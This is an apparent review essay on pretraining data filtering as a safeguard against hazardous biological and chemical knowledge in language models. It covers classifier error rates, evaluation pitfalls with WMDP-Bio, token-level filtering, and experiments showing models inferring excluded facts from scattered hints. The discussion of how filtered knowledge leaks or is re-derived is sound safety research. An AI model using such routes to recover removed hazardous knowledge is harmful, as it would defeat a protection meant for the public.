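A good scientist's hunches are better than random guesses and less certain than deductions. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions almost rule out such hunches, because a model that has to treat all unseen statements as equally likely has no reason to favour the true ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, November 2026) changes that assumption. It places a "frontier" of candidates, which the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle, between the observed facts and the huge mass of arbitrary statements. It compares this frontier to the zone of proximal development, an idea from educational psychology about problems at the edge of what a pupil can solve.

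Each candidate on the frontier has a probability of being true that lies between α and β. Uzunoglu and colleagues call a true statement from the frontier a discovery and a false one a hallucination, and they prove that a model cannot have one without the other. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.5, the model should make between 0.25 and 1 discovery for every hallucination on the frontier. They also define leakage, ρ, as the share of the model's probability on unseen statements that goes to the arbitrary mass instead of the frontier. With μ again standing for the once-seen rate, their two main theorems combine to give:

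α(1 − ρ)(μ − error terms) ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ β(μ + error terms)

If the once-seen rate is 0.10, leakage is 0.6, and α and β are unchanged, then ignoring the error terms, the lower bound is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.008 and the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Between 0.8% and 5% of the statements the model generates should therefore be true and absent from its training data. The error terms, which cover miscalibration and sampling error, matter in small datasets. With 10,000 documents and 95% confidence in each bound, sampling error alone widens the range to roughly 0.4% to 6.8%.

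The reasoning behind the bounds is the same as for the birdwatcher. A high once-seen rate means the data has sampled only part of what is true, so a calibrated model reserves more probability for statements it hasn't seen, and some of that probability goes to true ones.

### Two experiments on discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the prediction in materials science and genomics, using two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a description of a crystal's geometry with the identities of the atoms removed, and had to name the exact formula. The team trained the models on a database snapshot from November 2024 and tested them on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. Both models' pretraining data predated both snapshots.

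The team built training sets in which 0% to 100% of the examples came from chemical systems (combinations of elements) that each appeared only once in the set. They trained the models first on 10,000 examples of direct answers, then on 4,000 with worked reasoning. The table shows the share of new materials that gpt-oss-20b named correctly in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Once-seen rate in the training set | With the crystal description | Without it |
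|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 1.0 | 27.8% | 20.6% |

The gain from the lowest to the highest rate is 6.5 percentage points (standard error 1.1) with the description and 6.7 (standard error 1.8) without it. Most of the gain comes in the upper half of the range.

In the genomics task, a model was given a stretch of 200 DNA bases and had to find the single edit that would change gene activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts. DNA sequences don't fall into natural groups, so the team counted a sequence as once-seen if no other training example overlapped it by more than 150 bases. The training sets had 20,000 examples in the first stage and 4,000 in the second. Uzunoglu and colleagues plot the results but don't tabulate percentages. The success rate rose with the once-seen rate for both models, after both stages of training, with either one attempt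 or 16.

Variety in the training data might have explained the materials result, since a set with many once-seen examples usually covers more chemical systems. But discovery still rose when the team fixed the number of systems at 5,000 in a set of 10,000 examples and increased only how many of them appeared once. The effect disappeared when the team trained the models on the second-stage data three or five times, which made them less well calibrated at high once-seen rates, as the theory predicts.

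The experiments support the trend the theory predicts better than its exact numbers. When the once-seen rate is zero, the upper bound without error terms allows no discoveries, yet gpt-oss-20b named 21.3% of the new materials. This gap is understandable because the rate describes only the last stages of training, and the model had already learned a lot of chemistry in pretraining. The theorems also concern a single statement produced without a prompt, whereas the model had 16 attempts at a detailed question. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

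One of their side experiments shows how much the question can narrow the answers. gpt-oss-20b named 13.9% of the materials when given only the chemical elements and 27.8% when given the full input. Adding half of a reasoning trace written by a model that knew the answer raised this to 56.4%, and adding the whole trace raised it to 97.3%. As the inputs became more informative, the average number of different formulas among the 16 attempts fell from 13.67 to 1.39. A user who already knows a subject well may therefore get much more out of a filtered model than a novice would.

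### From discovery to filtering

Uzunoglu and colleagues were studying how to help models make discoveries, not hazards, so applying their paper to filtering requires some assumptions that may well be wrong. The most serious problem is that their bounds treat the training data as a random sample of true statements, whereas a filter deliberately removes one region of knowledge. The once-seen rate in the rest of the corpus may hardly change, so it can't measure how much the filter removed. Uzunoglu and colleagues accept that their prediction may not hold when the test material and the training data come from different distributions.

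Excluded facts would also have to lie on the frontier. Some may be too arbitrary relative to the retained material to be anywhere near it, while others may follow so directly from that material that deriving them hardly counts as discovery. Nobody has measured where facts about weapons fall relative to the frontier.

In the same paper, models trained on the genomics task did much worse at naming materials, and the once-seen rate in their genomics data made no difference. When the team mixed genomics data with materials data, a higher once-seen rate in the genomics part generally helped. This weak transfer between sciences is mildly good news for filtering, but gene regulation and crystals are very different subjects. Ordinary microbiology, which a narrow filter keeps, is much closer to the biology that developers want to exclude.

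### The argument from re-derivation

Critics of filtering think that a sufficiently capable model could rediscover the facts it removes. People originally worked out everything in the hazardous literature from general science and their own reasoning. A filter leaves the general science in the corpus, and developers are working hard to improve models' reasoning. A user might only need to describe the desired effect, without naming the weapon. On this view, a developer could prevent rediscovery only by removing general science or general reasoning, and either would ruin the model for ordinary work.

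Blocking a derivation requires breaking every route to the fact, but that could take much less than removing a whole science. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for a more limited removal of this kind, using facts about Harry Potter characters. If a model loses the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retains the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly, it can derive the first from the second. For each of 100 facts, the team mapped the chains of supporting facts and calculated a minimum cut, the smallest set of links that breaks every chain they found. They scored the damage to these chains from 0 (intact) to 1 (all broken).

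With one common unlearning method on Google's Gemma4-31B-Base, targeting only the 100 facts scored 0.55. Also targeting all the supporting facts scored 1.00, but the model's accuracy on a reasoning test fell from 0.81 to zero. The minimum cut scored 0.69 and left reasoning accuracy at 0.70. On Qwen3.5-27B, unlearning all the supporting facts barely affected reasoning, so the collapse on Gemma was probably caused more by a crude unlearning method than by the loss of facts about wizards' families.

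These results suggest that a middle course may be possible for a small set of facts. It becomes harder with more facts. On Qwen, the average score for the minimum cut fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200. Family trees are also easier to work with because a researcher can write down most of the routes. Nobody has a comparable list for chemistry or biology, so a developer has to guess how widely to filter. Anthropic faced this trade-off when it tried both narrow and broad filters.

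Defenders of filtering can also reply that the original discoveries took experiments as well as reasoning, and that no theory of the time could predict many of the results. If the retained texts neither report such a measurement nor allow a reader to estimate it, a model can't resolve the uncertainty by thinking longer. The critics' best precedent is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that Finzi and colleagues use to illustrate how computation can create knowledge. It reached superhuman strength from the rules of the game alone, without learning from human games. But AlphaZero could test every idea by playing it out. A model can't test a chemical reaction without an accurate simulation or a laboratory, and anyone with a laboratory still needs the tacit knowledge to use it.

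This reply is strong for individual measurements but weaker for whole subjects, because the retained literature may contain newer measurements or theories that make the original experiments unnecessary. The Livermore physicists, for example, didn't have to run any nuclear experiments of their own.

Another possible barrier is that a derivation may take many steps, and errors accumulate. If each step is right 90% of the time and nobody checks the work, a chain of 10 steps succeeds about 35% of the time and a chain of 50 about 0.5% of the time. A model that can check each step does far better, which is why long derivations are more practical in mathematics than in laboratory science. This barrier is likely to shrink. When Uzunoglu and colleagues let gpt-oss-20b reason for longer, it named more of the new materials, with no change to its training.

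The critics also had little direct evidence when they raised the argument against filtering experiments in 2025. Language models were still poor at original work, as at least one critic conceded. That is no longer a good reason to dismiss their argument. By the time Uzunoglu and colleagues published, AI models had contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and to a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that breaks down in finite time. Nobody had derived these results before, so finding them was presumably harder than repeating an old discovery while knowing it can be done.

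Mathematics is the critics' strongest case, because its facts are systematic and a computer can check a proof. In the materials task, where the facts are partly empirical, gpt-oss-20b missed more than 70% of the new formulas in 16 attempts, even after training on thousands of similar examples. The model is small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably do better. But the knowledge that developers want to exclude is closer to materials science than to pure mathematics, so a filtered model could probably recover less of it by reasoning alone than the mathematical breakthroughs suggest.

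## Filtering the corpus and measuring what the model fails to learn

Once a developer has decided what to exclude, it has to find that material among hundreds of millions of documents, and then check what the trained model doesn't know as a result. *Deep Ignorance*, the EleutherAI study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives the most detailed public account of both steps.

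### A blocklist and a second opinion

EleutherAI started with 24,453 scientific papers that the WMDP-Bio team had labelled as relevant to biological threats. A large language model processed about 15,000 of them and listed technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, it classified each term by whether it related to biological risk. EleutherAI kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences across the labelled papers and a set of ordinary biology papers were in the labelled ones. The resulting blocklist is broader than its purpose suggests. A random sample of its terms includes "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells".

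A program then looked up the terms in every document. The main corpus had about 410 million documents, and 91.58% of them contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in. The team tried two ways of dealing with the others:

- The strong filter discards every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of the "annealing" data, a smaller and better mixture of text that the models read at the end of pretraining.
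- The weak filter treats the main corpus in the same way. In the annealing data, it passes the suspicious documents to a classifier for a second opinion, and it removed only 4.96%.

The classifier is a version of ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed to analyse text, not write it. The team trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other forms. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and estimates the probability that each chunk contains target material. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so one chunk with a probability of just over 1% was enough to flag the whole document.

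Removing so much biology leaves the filtered model with less science in its training data, so a low score might only show that it is bad at science. For the weak filter, the team therefore replaced the removed text with documents that triggered the blocklist but passed the classifier. It also trained the filtered models twice on a little of the retained text, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

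The filter needs little computing power because looking up words takes hardly any, and fewer than a tenth of the documents reach the classifier. Running both stages on all the data would add 0.83% to the computation needed for training. The project did its pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and the expense of training helps explain why so few groups outside the big companies have compared filtered and unfiltered models.

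The weak filter removed some documents that would not help anyone build a weapon. The team published a few of the removed documents, chosen at random, including one about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid and another about oil prices during the Omicron wave.

### What a small error rate does to a large corpus

Mistakes like these are hard to avoid because hazardous documents are rare. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 0.1% are hazardous. A filter catches 95% of the hazardous ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

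| | Removed | Left in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |

About 11 of every 12 documents the filter removes are harmless, even though it seems accurate, because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1. The filter also leaves 50,000 hazardous documents in the corpus.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result from a real audit. A safety classifier rated documents in a large web corpus on a scale from safe to severe, and people checked 975 documents with the worst rating. They confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% to be benign. Typical false alarms included source code, spam and safety data sheets, which tell workers how to handle a chemical.

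Testing a classifier on a prepared set of examples can hide this problem. The EleutherAI blocklist caught 98% of the target documents in one such set, and 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. But targets made up more than a third of that set and are surely much rarer on the web. The team did not measure the catch rate on the corpus itself because labelling enough of it would have been too much work.

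Reviewing flagged documents a second time reduces false alarms but leaves more hazardous documents in the corpus. Suppose a classifier reviews the 10.94 million documents removed in the example above, restores 90% of the harmless ones and correctly rejects 95% of the hazardous ones. The number of harmless documents lost falls from about 10 million to 1 million, but the number of hazardous documents left in the corpus nearly doubles, from 50,000 to 97,500. That trade-off explains why a developer might choose a threshold as low as 0.0105.

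A filter hides obscure facts much better than famous ones, because famous facts appear in more documents. If a fact appears in three documents and the filter catches each with a probability of 95%, the chance of removing all three is 0.95³, or about 86%. For a fact that appears in 100 documents, the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and on average five copies survive. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is optimistic. The EleutherAI classifier learned only from English text, for example, so it might miss most copies of a fact that circulates mainly in another language.

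EleutherAI concluded from its results that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. Its blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the training data, most of it probably harmless, and the models' general abilities barely suffered. That conclusion is reasonable for a corpus with plenty of text to spare, but it is harder to accept for a model meant to help biologists, because the harmless text removed is concentrated in biology.

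### Why multiple choice misleads

To measure the filters' effect, the team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data and compared them with a model of the same design trained on the unfiltered corpus. The main test was WMDP-Bio, which offers four answers per question, so random guessing would score 25%.

Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%. Question writers tend to add qualifications to the correct answer to make it strictly true, and they put less care into the wrong ones. Three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when the team showed them only the four answers, without the question. A model can therefore do well on WMDP-Bio with little knowledge of biology.

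The team built two stricter tests. For the "robust" set, it dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. For the fill-in test, it kept 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options. The model under test never sees the four answers together. A program attaches each answer to the question in turn and measures how probable the model finds it:

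score(answer) = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model assigns to the answer's first token, *p*₂ the probability it assigns to the second given the first, and so on. Dividing by the number of tokens, *n*, keeps short answers from scoring higher merely because they are short. The answer with the highest score is taken as the model's choice. Guessing still gives an accuracy of about 25%, but the model can no longer compare the options and pick the one that looks most like a correct answer.

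One of the team's failed experiments also shows how clues in the questions can distort the results. The team added deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting this to make the models more ignorant, but further training on the false documents often raised their scores. The team suspects that biology vocabulary, even in nonsense text, prepared the models to exploit those clues.

### How much of the score survives

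Anthropic had meanwhile run a similar experiment, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), in which it filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team compared six kinds of classifier on test documents written by a language model, using the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a classifier catches every hazardous document and raises no false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what counts as harmful, scored highest at 0.96 but was too expensive to run on the whole corpus. The team instead used a much smaller model that it had trained on labelled examples, which scored 0.94.

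The team also used the small model and Claude in sequence, similar to EleutherAI's two stages. The model trained on the resulting corpus scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than the one trained on the unfiltered corpus. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents on which Claude did well. A good score on prepared examples evidently doesn't guarantee a good filter. The surest check is to train a model on the filtered corpus and test it.

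With the small classifier alone, the share of hazard questions that the model answered correctly fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. This looks like a tiny change, but the unfiltered twin had only a small lead over guesswork to lose. A fairer measure subtracts the 25% that guessing would earn from both figures:

surviving share = (filtered score − chance) / (unfiltered score − chance)

For Anthropic's models, the surviving share is (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7, or about two thirds, so the filter removed about a third of the model's measurable knowledge of the subject. Each score has a margin of error of ±0.4 points, so the surviving share could be from about 59% to 75%. The ratio becomes unreliable when the unfiltered twin barely beats chance, because a small error in either score then changes it greatly.

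Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on their tests of general knowledge, natural science, prose or code, though the results for mathematics fluctuated. They do not disclose the size of the model or how much text they removed.

The same calculation gives a less tidy picture of the EleutherAI models:

| Test | Unfiltered twin | Strong filter | Weak filter | Surviving share, strong | Surviving share, weak |
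|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP-Bio questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 54% | 58% |
| Guessable questions only | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 50% | 66% |
| Robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 53% | 49% |
| Fill-in test | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | none | 16% |

The best filters in *Deep Ignorance* pushed WMDP-Bio scores close to random chance on the fill-in test. On the robust multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept about half of the advantage over guessing that an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data had. EleutherAI's summary of the paper describes WMDP-Bio scores as close to chance, which is true only of the fill-in test.

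The difference has several possible causes. The robust set probably still contains some clues, because the team dropped a question only if all three models had guessed it. Seeing the options also lets a model use ordinary biology to eliminate some of them. A model that rules out one wrong answer per question and guesses among the other three will score 33%, about what the filtered models got. Sampling error also matters, because with 1,076 questions and a twin only 11 points above chance, the weak filter's true surviving share on the fill-in test could be anywhere from zero to about 40%.

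The team tested whether the filtered model scored lower only because it was less used to multiple-choice questions. They further trained the weakly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, in which the blocklist flagged none of the targeted biology. Both improved by about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them remained.

The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered twin on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam covering 57 subjects. The unfiltered twin scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered model 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the weak filter appeared to raise the score from 47% to 54%. There is no obvious reason removing virology would help with this, so differences of a few points between these models may reflect random variation in training more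 than the filter.

However, these models are small and not especially good. The team stopped training once the unfiltered twin passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a popular model of similar size, scores 72%. If the unfiltered twin had learned more, filtering could have made a larger difference. Biology may also be a favourable case for filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. EleutherAI's team makes a related distinction between precise facts, which come from a small number of documents that a filter can find, and tendencies such as rudeness, which need no special knowledge.

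### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text along with the hazardous parts, and it misses hazardous sentences in documents that are otherwise harmless. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities and medical knowledge is easy to test.

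Medical language was scattered throughout the corpus, a collection of educational web pages. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. A document-level classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing them would have needlessly discarded the non-medical half and left a lot of medical text in the remaining documents.

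Scraps like these can teach a model a surprising amount. Radford had earlier helped build GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019. Some of them contained an occasional French phrase, often inside an English sentence, and the developers found that the model could still produce basic French. A filter that discards only documents written mostly in French would have left those phrases in.

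Rathi and Radford used another language model's internal features to label tokens as medical or not, then trained a smaller classifier on those labels. They tried two ways of handling the tokens it flagged.

With masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. If *m* is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, the total penalty is:

loss = −(*m*₁ log *p*₁ + *m*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

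In the sentence "The nurse smiled and inserted the catheter", the filter might flag the last three words. The model would then learn nothing from predicting them, but it could still learn something about what catheters do by using them as context for the next sentence. Removal prevents this by also replacing each flagged token with a meaningless placeholder, but the model then has to make sense of text with missing words.

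Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on corpora that had lost between 3% and 50% of their tokens. For the same damage to medical prediction, both versions of token filtering did less damage to biology prediction than document filtering did, even though the document classifier had the higher F1 score (0.94 against 0.89). Each classifier was scored on its own task, and classifying whole documents is easier but leaves more medical text in the corpus.

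The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained on filtered text scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on general subjects. When the models wrote answers in their own words, the token-filtered ones were correct at most a tenth as often as the matching model trained on unfiltered text. Document filtering reduced accuracy less.

The filter has to be accurate and start early. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Starting to filter 40% of the way through training reduced the effect about tenfold. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then loses some general ability and has to be larger to make up for the lost text.

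The study also eases the worry that models lacking the relevant knowledge might fail to recognise questions they should refuse. After some training in refusing medical questions, the model trained with removal refused new ones about twice as often as its unfiltered counterpart, while still answering ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is being used harmfully. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

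### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as a loss of computing power. They measured how well unfiltered models of several sizes predict medical text, and found that the loss falls with the computing power *C* spent on training according to a power law:

loss ∝ *C*^(−α)

They then took a filtered model and asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. The slowdown is the ratio between the two:

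slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The second figure means that the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

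These slowdowns correspond to much smaller differences in loss. If α is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 30^0.05 = 1.19 times as high, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one 7,000^0.05 = 1.56 times as high. Loss falls slowly as computing power increases, so even a modest rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in computing power.

The larger figure probably also depends on extending the trend beyond the models in the series. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so training compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. An unfiltered model with one seven-thousandth of the compute would have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest in the main series had 61 million. The evidence that token filtering works much better than document filtering doesn't depend on the exact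 ratio.

### Why the effect grows with model size

In the same experiments, the slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering. Although larger models are generally better at learning from little data, they also learn more from the material that a filter removes. For example, removing a medical encyclopedia from the training data makes little difference to a tiny model, which would have retained little of it, but a bigger model would have remembered much more.

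In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. One test asked the models to predict the effects of mutations and measured how well their ranking agreed with laboratory results, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins improved by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071. The filtered model therefore improved about 36% as much as the unfiltered one, though with few viral tests the true figure could be anywhere from 13% to 60%. On other proteins, the filtered model improved 99% as much as the unfiltered one.

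Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the comparison of document and token filtering in *DETER* while testing a different safeguard. They measured each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions, which is higher when the model assigns those answers a lower probability. The table shows how much filtering raised this loss compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering |
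|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +2.39 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +2.47 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +2.61 |
| 1,030 million | +1.27 | +3.04 |

The effect of token filtering increased with model size, although the largest model's filter was also a little stricter. The effect of document filtering stayed about the same. This can be consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that both become more effective, because a constant gap in loss can mean a growing slowdown. With α at 0.05 again, a gap of 0.5 means an 11-fold slowdown if the unfiltered model's loss is 4, and a 22-fold slowdown if it is 3. Whether document filtering "gets better with scale" therefore depends partly on whether its effect is measured in loss or in slowdown. The two teams also used different medical texts, so their results needn't agree closely.

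The filtered protein model still improved as it grew, but more slowly than its unfiltered twin, so the gap between them widened. The gap shows how much the filter achieved, but the danger depends on what the filtered model can do, which could rise with every increase in size.

The trend may also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that slip through. The evidence is indirect. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that sufficiently large models extract useful information even from very noisy text. That study concerned filters that remove badly written or irrelevant pages, not hazardous ones, but 50,000 missed documents in a corpus of a billion are also a small amount of information among a lot of unrelated text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists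 as an open question whether larger models that learn more from each example will need increasingly extensive filtering. The language models in the token-filtering experiments had at most 1.8 billion parameters, so their trend is a weak basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger.

### Tests of memory more than of reasoning

Nearly all these results measure how well a model predicts or recognises material from the unfiltered corpus. This is the right way to check whether a filter removed what it was supposed to, but it is much less useful for judging whether the model could work out the answer itself.

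Of the measures, loss on medical text tests reasoning the least. It depends heavily on vocabulary and style, and a model that has never seen the word "catheter" will predict it badly even if it could quickly learn the concept. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this measure gives masking an unfair advantage, because masking acts directly on the loss. They added the exams and written answers for that reason.

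Exams come closer to measuring usable knowledge, but their format leaves the model little room to reason. In the fill-in test, the program reads the probabilities the model assigns to four ready-made answers, and the model writes nothing. EleutherAI's models were not trained to follow instructions at length or to produce long chains of reasoning, whereas current models are trained extensively in both.

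We also can't tell from the surviving share where the surviving knowledge came from. The answer may have been in a document that the filter missed, or the wording of the question may have contained a clue. The filtered model may also have used ordinary biology to eliminate the wrong options, or derived the answer from facts that stayed in the corpus. The remedy depends on the source. A better classifier helps with missed documents and a better exam helps with clues, but neither prevents derivation.

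The written answers from Rathi and Radford's models include failed derivations, in which the models extrapolated badly from the retained material. Asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the filtered models gave answers about low temperatures. They had evidently never learned the medical meaning of "cold", so they used the meaning it has in the rest of the corpus. A much larger model with time to reason would probably extrapolate better, and an exam that demands immediate answers could miss the improvement.

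To isolate inference, a researcher needs questions whose answers appear in no training document. Nobody can guarantee this for a web corpus of 410 million documents screened by an imperfect filter. Invented facts make it much easier, because the researcher can choose which hints the model reads and exclude the answer.

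## Testing whether scattered hints give an excluded fact back

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned language models on thousands of statements about a place called "City 50337". No single statement identified the place, but together they implied that it was Paris. When asked what City 50337 was, the models often answered correctly.

The team was interested in data filtering, where a developer might remove every statement of a dangerous fact but leave implicit evidence of it in the corpus, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. In the experiment, the city's identity represents the dangerous fact and the statements about the city represent the leftover evidence.

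### Reasoning without the evidence in view

Out-of-context reasoning is inference from information that was in a model's training data but isn't in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to Berglund and colleagues, who in 2023 fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, an invented chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

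Reasoning over text in the prompt is easier to follow than out-of-context reasoning. If a user pastes in a list of distances, the model can draw on all of them while it answers, and an observer can see what evidence it had. In out-of-context reasoning, the evidence has already changed the model's parameters, and the model can't reread it. An observer who searches the training data for the conclusion won't find it stated there.

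Berglund's model had at least read a plain description of Pangolin. Treutlein and colleagues provided only indirect evidence, spread over many documents. They describe the set-up in terms of a hidden value *z*:

training documents *D* ~ φ_T(*z*), test questions *Q* ~ φ_E(*z*)

Here *z* might be "City 50337 is Paris". The process φ_T generates documents that depend on *z* without stating it. The process φ_E generates questions of a different kind, which a model can answer reliably only if it has learned *z*.

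### The hidden city

The team chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a random five-digit code. Each training document stated the distance or compass direction between a coded city and another place, nearly always a known city at least 2,000 km away. Without that minimum distance, the model could have guessed a coded city's location from a nearby one.

A single distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, places City 50337 somewhere on a ring about 19,000 km long. A distance of 11,800 km from Santiago gives a second ring, which crosses the first at two points, and the distance to a third city normally rules out one of them. The team also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km and rounded it to the nearest hundred, so that the model couldn't match it to a figure learned in pretraining.

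The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 ten times, with new codes each time. Each run used 25,225 documents, about 5,000 per coded city, and showed the model each document once. When the team asked which city a code stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, not counting refusals. Guessing at random among the five cities would average 20%. The team also asked for a typical local food, with four wrong options from neighbouring countries, and the model gave the correct option an average probability of 57%. This takes two steps, identifying the city and then recalling its food, because no training document mentioned what people eat in City 50337. GPT-4 did much better on these questions.

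For comparison, the team put up to 200 relevant documents in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model without the fine-tuning. This model did no better than the baselines, such as its own score on the multiple-choice questions without any documents. The fine-tuned model therefore probably learned the location during training, rather than recalling the distances and working it out when asked.

The instructions accompanying every document explained that a GPS company had given cities around the world unique codes and knew their real names, so the model did not have to infer that the codes stood for cities.

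The choice of cities also helped. An ideal reasoner would weigh the evidence against how likely each city was to begin with:

P(city | distances) ∝ P(city) × P(distances | city)

With enough measurements, the last factor should outweigh any initial preference, but this did not happen with GPT-3.5. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned models answered Istanbul, even when the team gave them distances to nearby cities in Turkey. Yet they could tell Paris from London, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul. The models seem to have failed because Ankara is less famous than Istanbul. The team dealt with this by testing only famous cities, so the 56% is a success rate for favourable cases.

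### Coins, functions and hidden switches

In the other four tasks, the hidden value was a number or a rule. The results in the table are for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What the model read | What it had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of named coins | Whether a coin lands one way 70% or 80% of the time | Answered 80% in both cases, but with different confidence |
| Functions | Pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6 | The rule, here "divide by 3 and round down" | Wrote correct code for most simple rules, but struggled with more complex ones |
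| Mixture of functions | Pairs produced by one of two unnamed rules | Which two rules out of five | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden 0 or 1 | Gave the right value an average probability of 80% (chance is 50%) |

A model needs at least 122 flips to tell the two kinds of biased coin apart with 90% confidence, so the coin task tests whether it can combine many weak hints. All the models preferred the 80% answer, but those trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly. The team could correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models from the probabilities alone. A tester who looked only at the models' answers would have missed that they had learned something about the bias. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read such probabilities directly.

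The function task is closer to discovering something new, because the model has to construct a function instead of matching a code to a famous name. The model handled even functions such as "add 883", which are unlikely to be common in pretraining data. Combining hidden functions was much harder. When asked to apply one after another, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even though the team had trained it on examples of combining other functions.

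The poor result with unnamed rules is only mildly encouraging for filtering. A name gives the model something to connect hints to, and a hazard's name usually remains in the training data after filtering.

Later work extended the finding to a model's own behaviour. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to choose risky options and found that some of the models could then describe themselves as risky, although the training data contained only choices.

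### Sparse hints in real text

In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences about real hazards, because these would require much more complex reasoning. Their hints were also unusually dense, since about one training document in five concerned each coded city. If 5,000 hints were scattered through a corpus of 410 million documents, the size of the one EleutherAI filtered, only one document in 82,000 would contain a hint, and nothing would mark those documents as related. But the team notes that real text is more varied than its artificial documents, which might make inference easier.

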